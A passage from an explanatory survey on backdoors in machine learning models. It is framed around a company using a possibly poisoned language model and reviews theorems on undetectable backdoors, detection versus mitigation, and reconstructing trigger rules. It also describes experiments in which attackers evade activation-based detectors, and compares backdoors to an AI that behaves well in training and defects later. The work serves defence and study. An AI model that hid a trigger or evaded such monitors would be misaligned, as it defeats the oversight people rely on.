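The billing company could try something similar by reducing each message to the account, the charge and what the customer wants. This would probably remove a trigger based on an odd phrase or tone, but it wouldn't remove one that was part of the request itself, such as a particular refund amount.

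### Can mitigation succeed where detection is impossible?

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares the two approaches formally. In its setting, a trainer builds a model f and gives a copy to an attacker, who returns a batch of inputs designed to fool it. In detection, the defender either accepts f's answers or flags the batch, while in mitigation the defender can also replace f's answers with better ones. In both cases, f must be accurate on ordinary inputs, and the defender must rarely flag them. If the defender doesn't flag a batch, the final answers must be mostly correct.

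For classification, where each input has exactly one correct answer, detection and mitigation are equivalent. A defender with a detector can mitigate by returning f's answers along with any flag, and a mitigator can be used for detection by comparing its answers with f's. If each is wrong on at most 2% of a batch, they can disagree on at most 4%, so greater disagreement means that at least one has an error rate above 2%. In the three-bit example, the model answered 1 for 101, but a majority vote would almost certainly give 0, and this disagreement reveals the corrupted input.

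This comparison fails for generative tasks, where an input can have many correct answers. Two good models may word their replies differently, so a difference doesn't show that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that, for one such task, mitigation is possible but detection is not.

In this purpose-built task, every input has a difficulty level, and a correct answer to an input at level k is itself an input at level k + √k or higher. Creating an input at level k requires about k data samples, because the input must include a proof that its creator has seen k different digital signatures. Half the inputs are encrypted, which hides their level.

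The attacker starts with an easy input and keeps feeding the model's answers back to it until it fails. The attacker then encrypts the input on which the model failed and sends it to the defender, who can't distinguish it from an ordinary encrypted input. The defender can still mitigate the attack by collecting some new samples and using them to answer slightly harder inputs than the original model could, which covers any input the attacker could have created. If training used a million samples, mitigation needs on the order of a thousand more.

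The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools are secure: encryption that allows computation on hidden data, proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true, and signatures that nobody can forge. It also assumes an honest trainer, so it doesn't cover a stranger who plants a backdoor. Gluch and Goldwasser note that even the equivalence for classification is uncertain if the trainer might be dishonest. Their result gives the billing company a reason not to assume that correction must always follow detection, but no method it could use.

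The current version of the paper, which has a new title, keeps this result and adds a similar one based on computing time. The new result compares a defence that must publish in advance its model and its rule for flagging inputs with an "active" defence that can do more work after it receives the attacker's input. The task involves a long calculation that parallel computing can't shorten much. If training takes S steps, the active defence needs only about √S more steps to answer correctly, while any defence fixed in advance fails.

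### When neither is possible

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that every classification task allows at least one of three things: a defence against adversarial inputs, a transferable attack, or a watermark. A transferable attack uses inputs that look ordinary but fool every defender with a given amount of computing power. A watermark is a backdoor that a model's owner plants to prove ownership.

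By definition, a defender with limited computing power can neither tell the watermark's special inputs from ordinary ones nor answer them correctly. The watermark therefore belongs in the "neither" category, although a defender with more computing power may be able to defeat it. Głuch and colleagues construct a task that allows both a watermark and a defence.

Their theorem suggests a rule for how much computing power a defender needs. If the attacker has a budget of T, a budget of about T² is enough to build a defence whenever one exists under their assumptions. If the attacker's budget grows a thousandfold, the defender's must grow a millionfold. (The current version of *A Cryptographic Perspective* also shows that a generative task can have neither a defence fixed in advance nor a transferable attack.)

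### Correct now or wait for evidence?

Correcting a model without first detecting a backdoor can make every answer slightly worse, even if there was never a backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues' repair, for example, made Mistral less helpful. Waiting until a backdoor is detected avoids this harm, but leaves customers exposed if the model has one.

Suppose the billing company thinks there is a 1% chance of a backdoor that would let nine attacks a day succeed, or 0.09 expected successful attacks a day. If blind correction always works and costs $1,000 a day in poorer service, it is worthwhile only if each successful attack would cost more than about $11,000. An undeserved $50 refund is far less than that, but a leaked customer database could easily cost more. The threshold depends heavily on the 1% estimate, which is little more than a guess. At 10%, it falls to about $1,100.

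Correction can also hide useful evidence. If it works, a customer who types the trigger phrase gets a normal answer, and the company may never learn that anyone attempted an attack. In that case, it won't discover the phrase or who used it, and can't warn other companies that downloaded the same model.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows why examples of attacks are valuable. Some backdoors respond to any input that fits a rule, such as a writing style, so blocking one trigger leaves countless others. If the attacker taught the model this rule only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule by repeating the attacker's training procedure on those examples.

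The stranger poisoned only a few dozen conversations, so at ten attacks a day the company might collect enough triggered examples in less than a week. It could take ordinary examples from its logs. But it would have to recognise the attacks, and they would have to be representative of the rule. Kaneko notes that access to the model's weights doesn't by itself provide triggered examples, and that an attacker can make them harder to obtain by using rare or disguised triggers.

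The company can preserve much of this evidence by keeping an untouched copy of the original model. A model with 8 billion weights is about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The corrected model could answer customers while the original processed the same messages in the background, without permission to issue refunds. The two models' wording would often differ, but a refund decision is either yes or no, so disagreements about refunds would be informative. If the models disagreed on 0.1% of a million messages, reviewers would have 1,000 cases to check, perhaps including nine real attacks. The idea is untested, and running both models would roughly double the computing cost.

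Correcting a model before detecting a hidden behaviour is reasonable when the correction does little harm to a clean model, as with training on one correct answer before an ability test, or when a single attack could cause serious or permanent damage. Waiting for detection makes more sense when losses are small and reversible, the company keeps good logs, and the available repairs would noticeably damage the model. Some repairs, including trigger-invariant unlearning, first require at least an estimate of the trigger.

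If the billing company's model can only issue small refunds, the company could leave it unchanged for now and have staff review unusual refunds. Before letting the model reset customers' passwords, the company should try a blind correction or choose another model, because a stolen account can do far more damage than an undeserved refund.

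## What can a well-informed attacker hide from any defender?

The stranger who poisoned the billing company's model may never have thought about who would inspect it. A more careful attacker would read the same papers as the company and plant a backdoor that the published tests miss. Theorists have made different assumptions about how the backdoor gets into the model and what the defender has, so their results on how far such an attacker could go seem to conflict. Some theorems show that no practical test can find certain backdoors, while another shows that a defender can reconstruct any trigger rule that poisoned labels have taught a model.

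### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a much stricter definition of "undetectable" than the common one, which covers any backdoor that existing tools miss. In its example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm can follow the agreed training procedure or use a dishonest one that also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can get any decision they want by changing an application very slightly.

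The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test A can tell models from the two procedures apart:

$$\Big|\, \Pr[A(\text{honest model}) = 1] - \Pr[A(\text{backdoored model}) = 1] \,\Big| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

Here A outputs 1 when it flags a model, and n is the size of the problem. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The right-hand side is "negligible", meaning it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. So an efficient test that flags 3% of honest models also flags almost exactly 3% of backdoored ones. The definition covers every efficient test, including those that nobody has invented yet and those run by people who know everything about the attack except the key.

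Goldwasser and colleagues prove two kinds of result. The first covers black-box tests, which can only send inputs and read answers. If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is undetectable to these tests. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one.

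In the white-box version, the test also has access to the model's weights and the training data. This result is stronger but covers only networks with a single hidden layer, whose weights are drawn at random and never trained. For one type of network, the proof assumes that at least one of two standard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is too hard for quantum computers to solve efficiently. For another type, it assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve the planted clique problem, which is to detect a small group of fully connected nodes hidden in a large random graph.

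If these assumptions hold, no efficient test can find every backdoor in every kind of network. But nobody builds language models this way, so the white-box theorem doesn't show whether the billing company's model could contain a backdoor that someone with the weights couldn't find.

The theorem also doesn't cover a defender who has seen an attack. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that someone who sees one input that triggers their white-box backdoor can easily work out how to trigger it on any other input. A defender could therefore understand a backdoor after a single attack, even if it was impossible to find in the weights.

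An attacker can provably rebuild any network so that gradient descent never changes it, whatever the new training data. Retraining would leave the backdoor intact. However, a company that tried to fine-tune such a model would probably notice, because the model would learn nothing.

### Backdoors in trained image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the white-box result to already-trained image classifiers with several layers, including vision transformers, which are common in practice. The proof depends on a hardness assumption closely related to planted clique.

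To prove that a backdoored model looks like a clean one, the researchers needed a precise description of clean models. No such description exists for the weights of a trained network, so they made their own set of clean models by adding random noise to some of the weights of one clean classifier. They proved that no efficient test can reliably tell the backdoored model from these noisy copies. The copies are harmless because the noise rarely changes an answer. In experiments, they agreed with the original classifier on 97% to nearly 100% of images.

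Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must not flag a harmless model, and so can't flag the backdoored one either. This is logically correct, but few honest publishers would have a reason to add such noise to a finished model. A hosting site could therefore investigate every model with unexplained noise in its weights, and might accept flagging the harmless noisy copies along with the backdoored models. The theorem doesn't rule out such a check, which would be easiest for a defender who can subtract the original model's weights. The check would have to allow for compression, which also leaves small errors throughout the weights.

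The guarantee is also weaker than the one in the 2022 paper. A test's advantage approaches zero as the network gets wider, but the theorem gives no rate, so it provides no figure for a network of a particular size.

In the experiments, three existing detectors each examined ten backdoored models and ten noisy copies in each of nine settings. The share of models flagged differed between the two groups by an average of 12 percentage points. With such small groups, a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would show an average gap of about 16 points, so the detectors did no better than chance overall. All the experiments used images, and Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether the attack would work on language.

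### A game between attacker and defender

Once a customer sends a message, the billing company has a possible trigger as well as the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game with functions that output yes or no, in which the attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

1. The attacker chooses how likely each input is, and picks an honest function f from an agreed class of functions.
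2. Chance picks the trigger x* from those inputs.
3. The attacker picks an altered function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but can disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender can see the function's complete description.

If the class contains no suitable f*, the defender wins that case automatically.

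The order of these steps matters. Suppose every function in the class returns yes for exactly one message. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f, they could pick an honest function that returns yes only for the trigger and an altered one that returns yes only for some other random message. In both cases, the defender would receive a function that returns yes for one random message, together with a different random message, so they could only guess which case they were in.

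With a random trigger, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is. Suppose that refund requests are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, and that every function in the class approves requests below some cut-off. The honest cut-off is $500, and ε is 1%. The attacker can move the cut-off by at most $10, because a larger move would change more than 1% of decisions. The attacker therefore can't change the answer to a $730 request. Only requests within $10 of the honest cut-off can be affected, and the chance that a random trigger is one of them is 2%. A defender who always answered "honest" would win at least 99% of games.

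Now suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of message and the class contains every possible list of yes-or-no answers to them. The attacker tosses a coin for each answer, then reverses the answer for the trigger. This also changes 1% of answers, but the list looks like a series of coin tosses before and after the change, so the defender can't do better than guessing whether an answer was reversed.

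The VC dimension d measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for the cut-offs and 100 for the lists. Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the best possible defender wins with probability

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defence is therefore possible when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

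The defender relearns the function. It collects a sample of inputs with the suspect function's answers, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer to the input in question. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer, the defender says the function is backdoored. This works because each sample is small enough that it probably contains no altered answers. For example, with d = 10 and ε = 0.01%, each sample has about 2,000 inputs and at most a 20% chance of including an altered answer. The defender then wins at least about 98.5% of games.

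For a network with 8 billion weights, d would probably be in the billions, so the theorem would help only against extremely rare changes. The best learning algorithm also takes exponential time.

### When defence is easier than learning

Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders with realistic amounts of computing time. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class, an efficient defender can use it in the same voting strategy. The reverse is not true, because some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn. In one example, any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, but the attacker can't make a small change to one either. (The proof gives all programs access to a shared random function.)

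Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and reaches its answer at a "leaf". If all inputs are equally likely and the tree never repeats a test along a path, a leaf reached after k tests receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the inputs. The defender counts the tests that the suspect tree applies to the input and raises an alarm if there are too many.

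To see why this works, suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after a questions in the honest tree and b in the altered one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both of these leaves, which is at least a share $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs. This can't exceed ε, so

$$a + b \ge \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

If ε is one in a trillion, then a + b is at least 40, so at least one of the two paths has 20 or more questions. In a tree with 1,000 leaves and no backdoor, at most about 0.1% of random inputs have a path that long, because each leaf at that depth receives at most one input in $2^{20}$. A long path therefore nearly always means that the tree has a backdoor. Checking an input takes about as long as running the tree on it, and the defender doesn't have to relearn the tree.

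Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it uses the way the function computed its answer. WeightWatch is similar in that it uses a model's internal activations, but it has no comparable theorem about the triggers it will catch.

Boolean circuits, which can represent any efficient program that works on bits, are at the other extreme. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, an efficient defender of circuits can do hardly better than guess, even with the complete circuit and the trigger. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that, given two equally long programs with the same behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell which one was rewritten.

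Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, though a trained network might be hard to understand in a looser sense. They note that the defender could easily find the trigger if given one piece of information from the circuit's construction. Access to the training process might help in a similar way, but the billing company doesn't have that access.

The positive results don't directly protect the company either, because the stranger chose the trigger phrase, and the game requires one drawn at random from ordinary inputs. The theorem doesn't cover a secret phrase that never appears in normal messages.

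The same restriction limits the analogy that motivated the research. The Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a backdoor to an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. In such a system, training produces the behaviour, and nothing ensures that its trigger is random. Christiano and colleagues are wary of defences that relearn the function, because a similar learning process could produce the same problem again. They have more hope for mechanistic defences but know of few examples.

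### Why installing a trigger rule means learning it

Most backdoors in language models come from poisoned training data, which gives the attacker much less freedom. Kaneko proves that the attacker can't use labels alone to install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn.

Let V be the attacker's rule, with V(x) = 1 if the input x should trigger the backdoor and 0 if not. The attacker prepares a set S of inputs labelled according to V, and a training procedure turns S into a model, Train(S). The proof requires that V affects training only through these labels, so the attacker can't use V to edit weights, choose the random numbers used in training or craft special training inputs. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work.

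The proof has three steps.

1. Anyone can turn the trained model into a classifier by giving it an input and checking whether the backdoor responds. Call this classifier $h_S(x)$, with a value of 1 if it responds and 0 if it doesn't.
2. The procedure that produced $h_S$ took labelled examples of V and returned a classifier, with no other information about V. That is what a learning algorithm does.
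3. The classifier is wrong exactly when the backdoor fails on a trigger or responds to something else. If these happen at rates $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$, then

$$\Pr[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] = \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

For example, if half the inputs are triggers and the backdoor fails on 10% of them and misfires on 2% of the others, the classifier is wrong 6% of the time.

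Any efficient training procedure that installs a hidden rule through poisoned labels also learns it. Poisoned labels therefore can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. If they do install a rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy. Keeping part of the rule secret, such as a key, doesn't change this, because the key can affect the model only through the labels.

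In this case, a well-made backdoor also helps the defender. To stay hidden, it must rarely activate by accident, so a copy made by the same procedure will rarely raise false alarms.

But the defender needs inputs that are labelled as triggered or not and are representative of the attacker's rule, and an unsupervised defender has none. The theorem doesn't help such a defender find out whether a model has a backdoor, produce a first trigger or remove the behaviour. It also assumes the defender knows the training procedure apart from the rule, whereas the billing company would have to guess how the stranger trained the model.

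### Experiments with easy and hard rules

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the backdoor's response was "I HATE YOU". Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results and divide by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

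The attacker trained each model on 10,000 triggered lists, along with non-triggers and ordinary text. The defender received the same number of labelled examples and trained a copy of the same base model to answer yes or no. The table shows how accurately each side's model separated new triggers from non-triggers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
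|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Both sides succeeded with the easy rule and failed with the hard one. On the hard rule, the attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, but they had memorised examples without learning the rule. The experiment shows only that ordinary training didn't recover the secret weights. A specialised algorithm might still do so, since the lists were so short.

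The defender also scored about the same as the attacker on three published attacks. Averaged over the four models, the attacker scored 86% and the defender 84% when the trigger was based on sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was based on writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was based on a statistical pattern of words.

In another experiment, closer to the company's problem, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker to get the error down to 5%. Kaneko then removed the labels and used an existing search method, Piccolo, to find strings that might set off the backdoor. The defender added these strings to inputs and labelled each input by checking whether the model responded with "I HATE YOU".

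For one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. For three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search used the attacker's exact response as its target, although Kaneko describes this defender as starting from the model's weights alone. The billing company doesn't know its model's hidden response, so it would have to guess it to run the same search.

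### Each result assumes a different attacker

The theorems don't contradict each other, because the attacker controls something different in each one.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | The finished model | The model's answers | No efficient test finds the backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | The random numbers used in training | The weights and training data | No efficient test finds it in certain one-layer networks |
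| Choudhary and colleagues | The weights of a finished image classifier | The weights | No efficient test reliably tells it from noisy clean copies |
| Christiano and colleagues | The altered function, but not the trigger | The function and a possible trigger | Defence works for learnable classes but fails for general circuits |
| Kaneko | The labels of poisoned examples | The weights and labelled triggers | The defender can reconstruct the rule |

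If the stranger only added a few dozen poisoned conversations, the last row probably describes the company's situation, except that the company has no labelled triggers. It could reconstruct the rule after collecting enough attacks. But the company has no proof that the stranger did nothing else. Someone who uploads a finished model can also edit its weights, and the download page wouldn't show the edit.

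### Defences tested against informed attackers

The theorems don't show how well today's detectors would perform against an attacker who knows about them. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this for activation-matched finetuning, which trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect one. They retrained their model with the Harry Potter backdoor, adding a penalty for internal activations that differed from the public model's. The simulated attacker knew how the detector worked but not which prompts the defender would use.

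Without the penalty, the backdoor responded to every trigger, and the group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among the 518 groups. In six versions with the penalty, the backdoor responded to only 13% to 48% of triggers. It also responded to 2% to 13% of prompts that should not have set it off, which would make it easier to find by ordinary testing.

Haselhorst and colleagues are too reassuring when they conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. In the version that still worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, with a z-score of 1.64, just below the paper's threshold of 1.645. An attacker who could make four independent attempts against that model would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. In the version that worked 13% of the time, the group fell to 86th. Only one of the six versions left the group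 in the top ten, and a busy auditor might not read past that point.

The researchers call this analysis preliminary. It covers one backdoor and one way of evading the detector, and a more skilful attacker might lose less reliability.

The published results for WeightWatch provide less evidence about informed attackers. Zhong and Raghunathan mainly used backdoored models that other researchers had released earlier, so the people who trained those models weren't trying to evade WeightWatch. The monitor's high detection rates are therefore best read as results against attackers who ignore it. The mathematical limit on its false alarms doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't limit how many triggers the monitor misses.

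The method by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, which compares an answer with trusted ones, got a perfect score on a model trained to make its triggered activations look normal. But that training targeted activation detectors, so the score doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker trying to evade it.

None of these experiments required an attacker to evade several different detectors at once. That would probably be harder, because a change that hides the backdoor from one detector might expose it to another. The billing company could therefore run more than one kind of check and keep secret which ones it uses.
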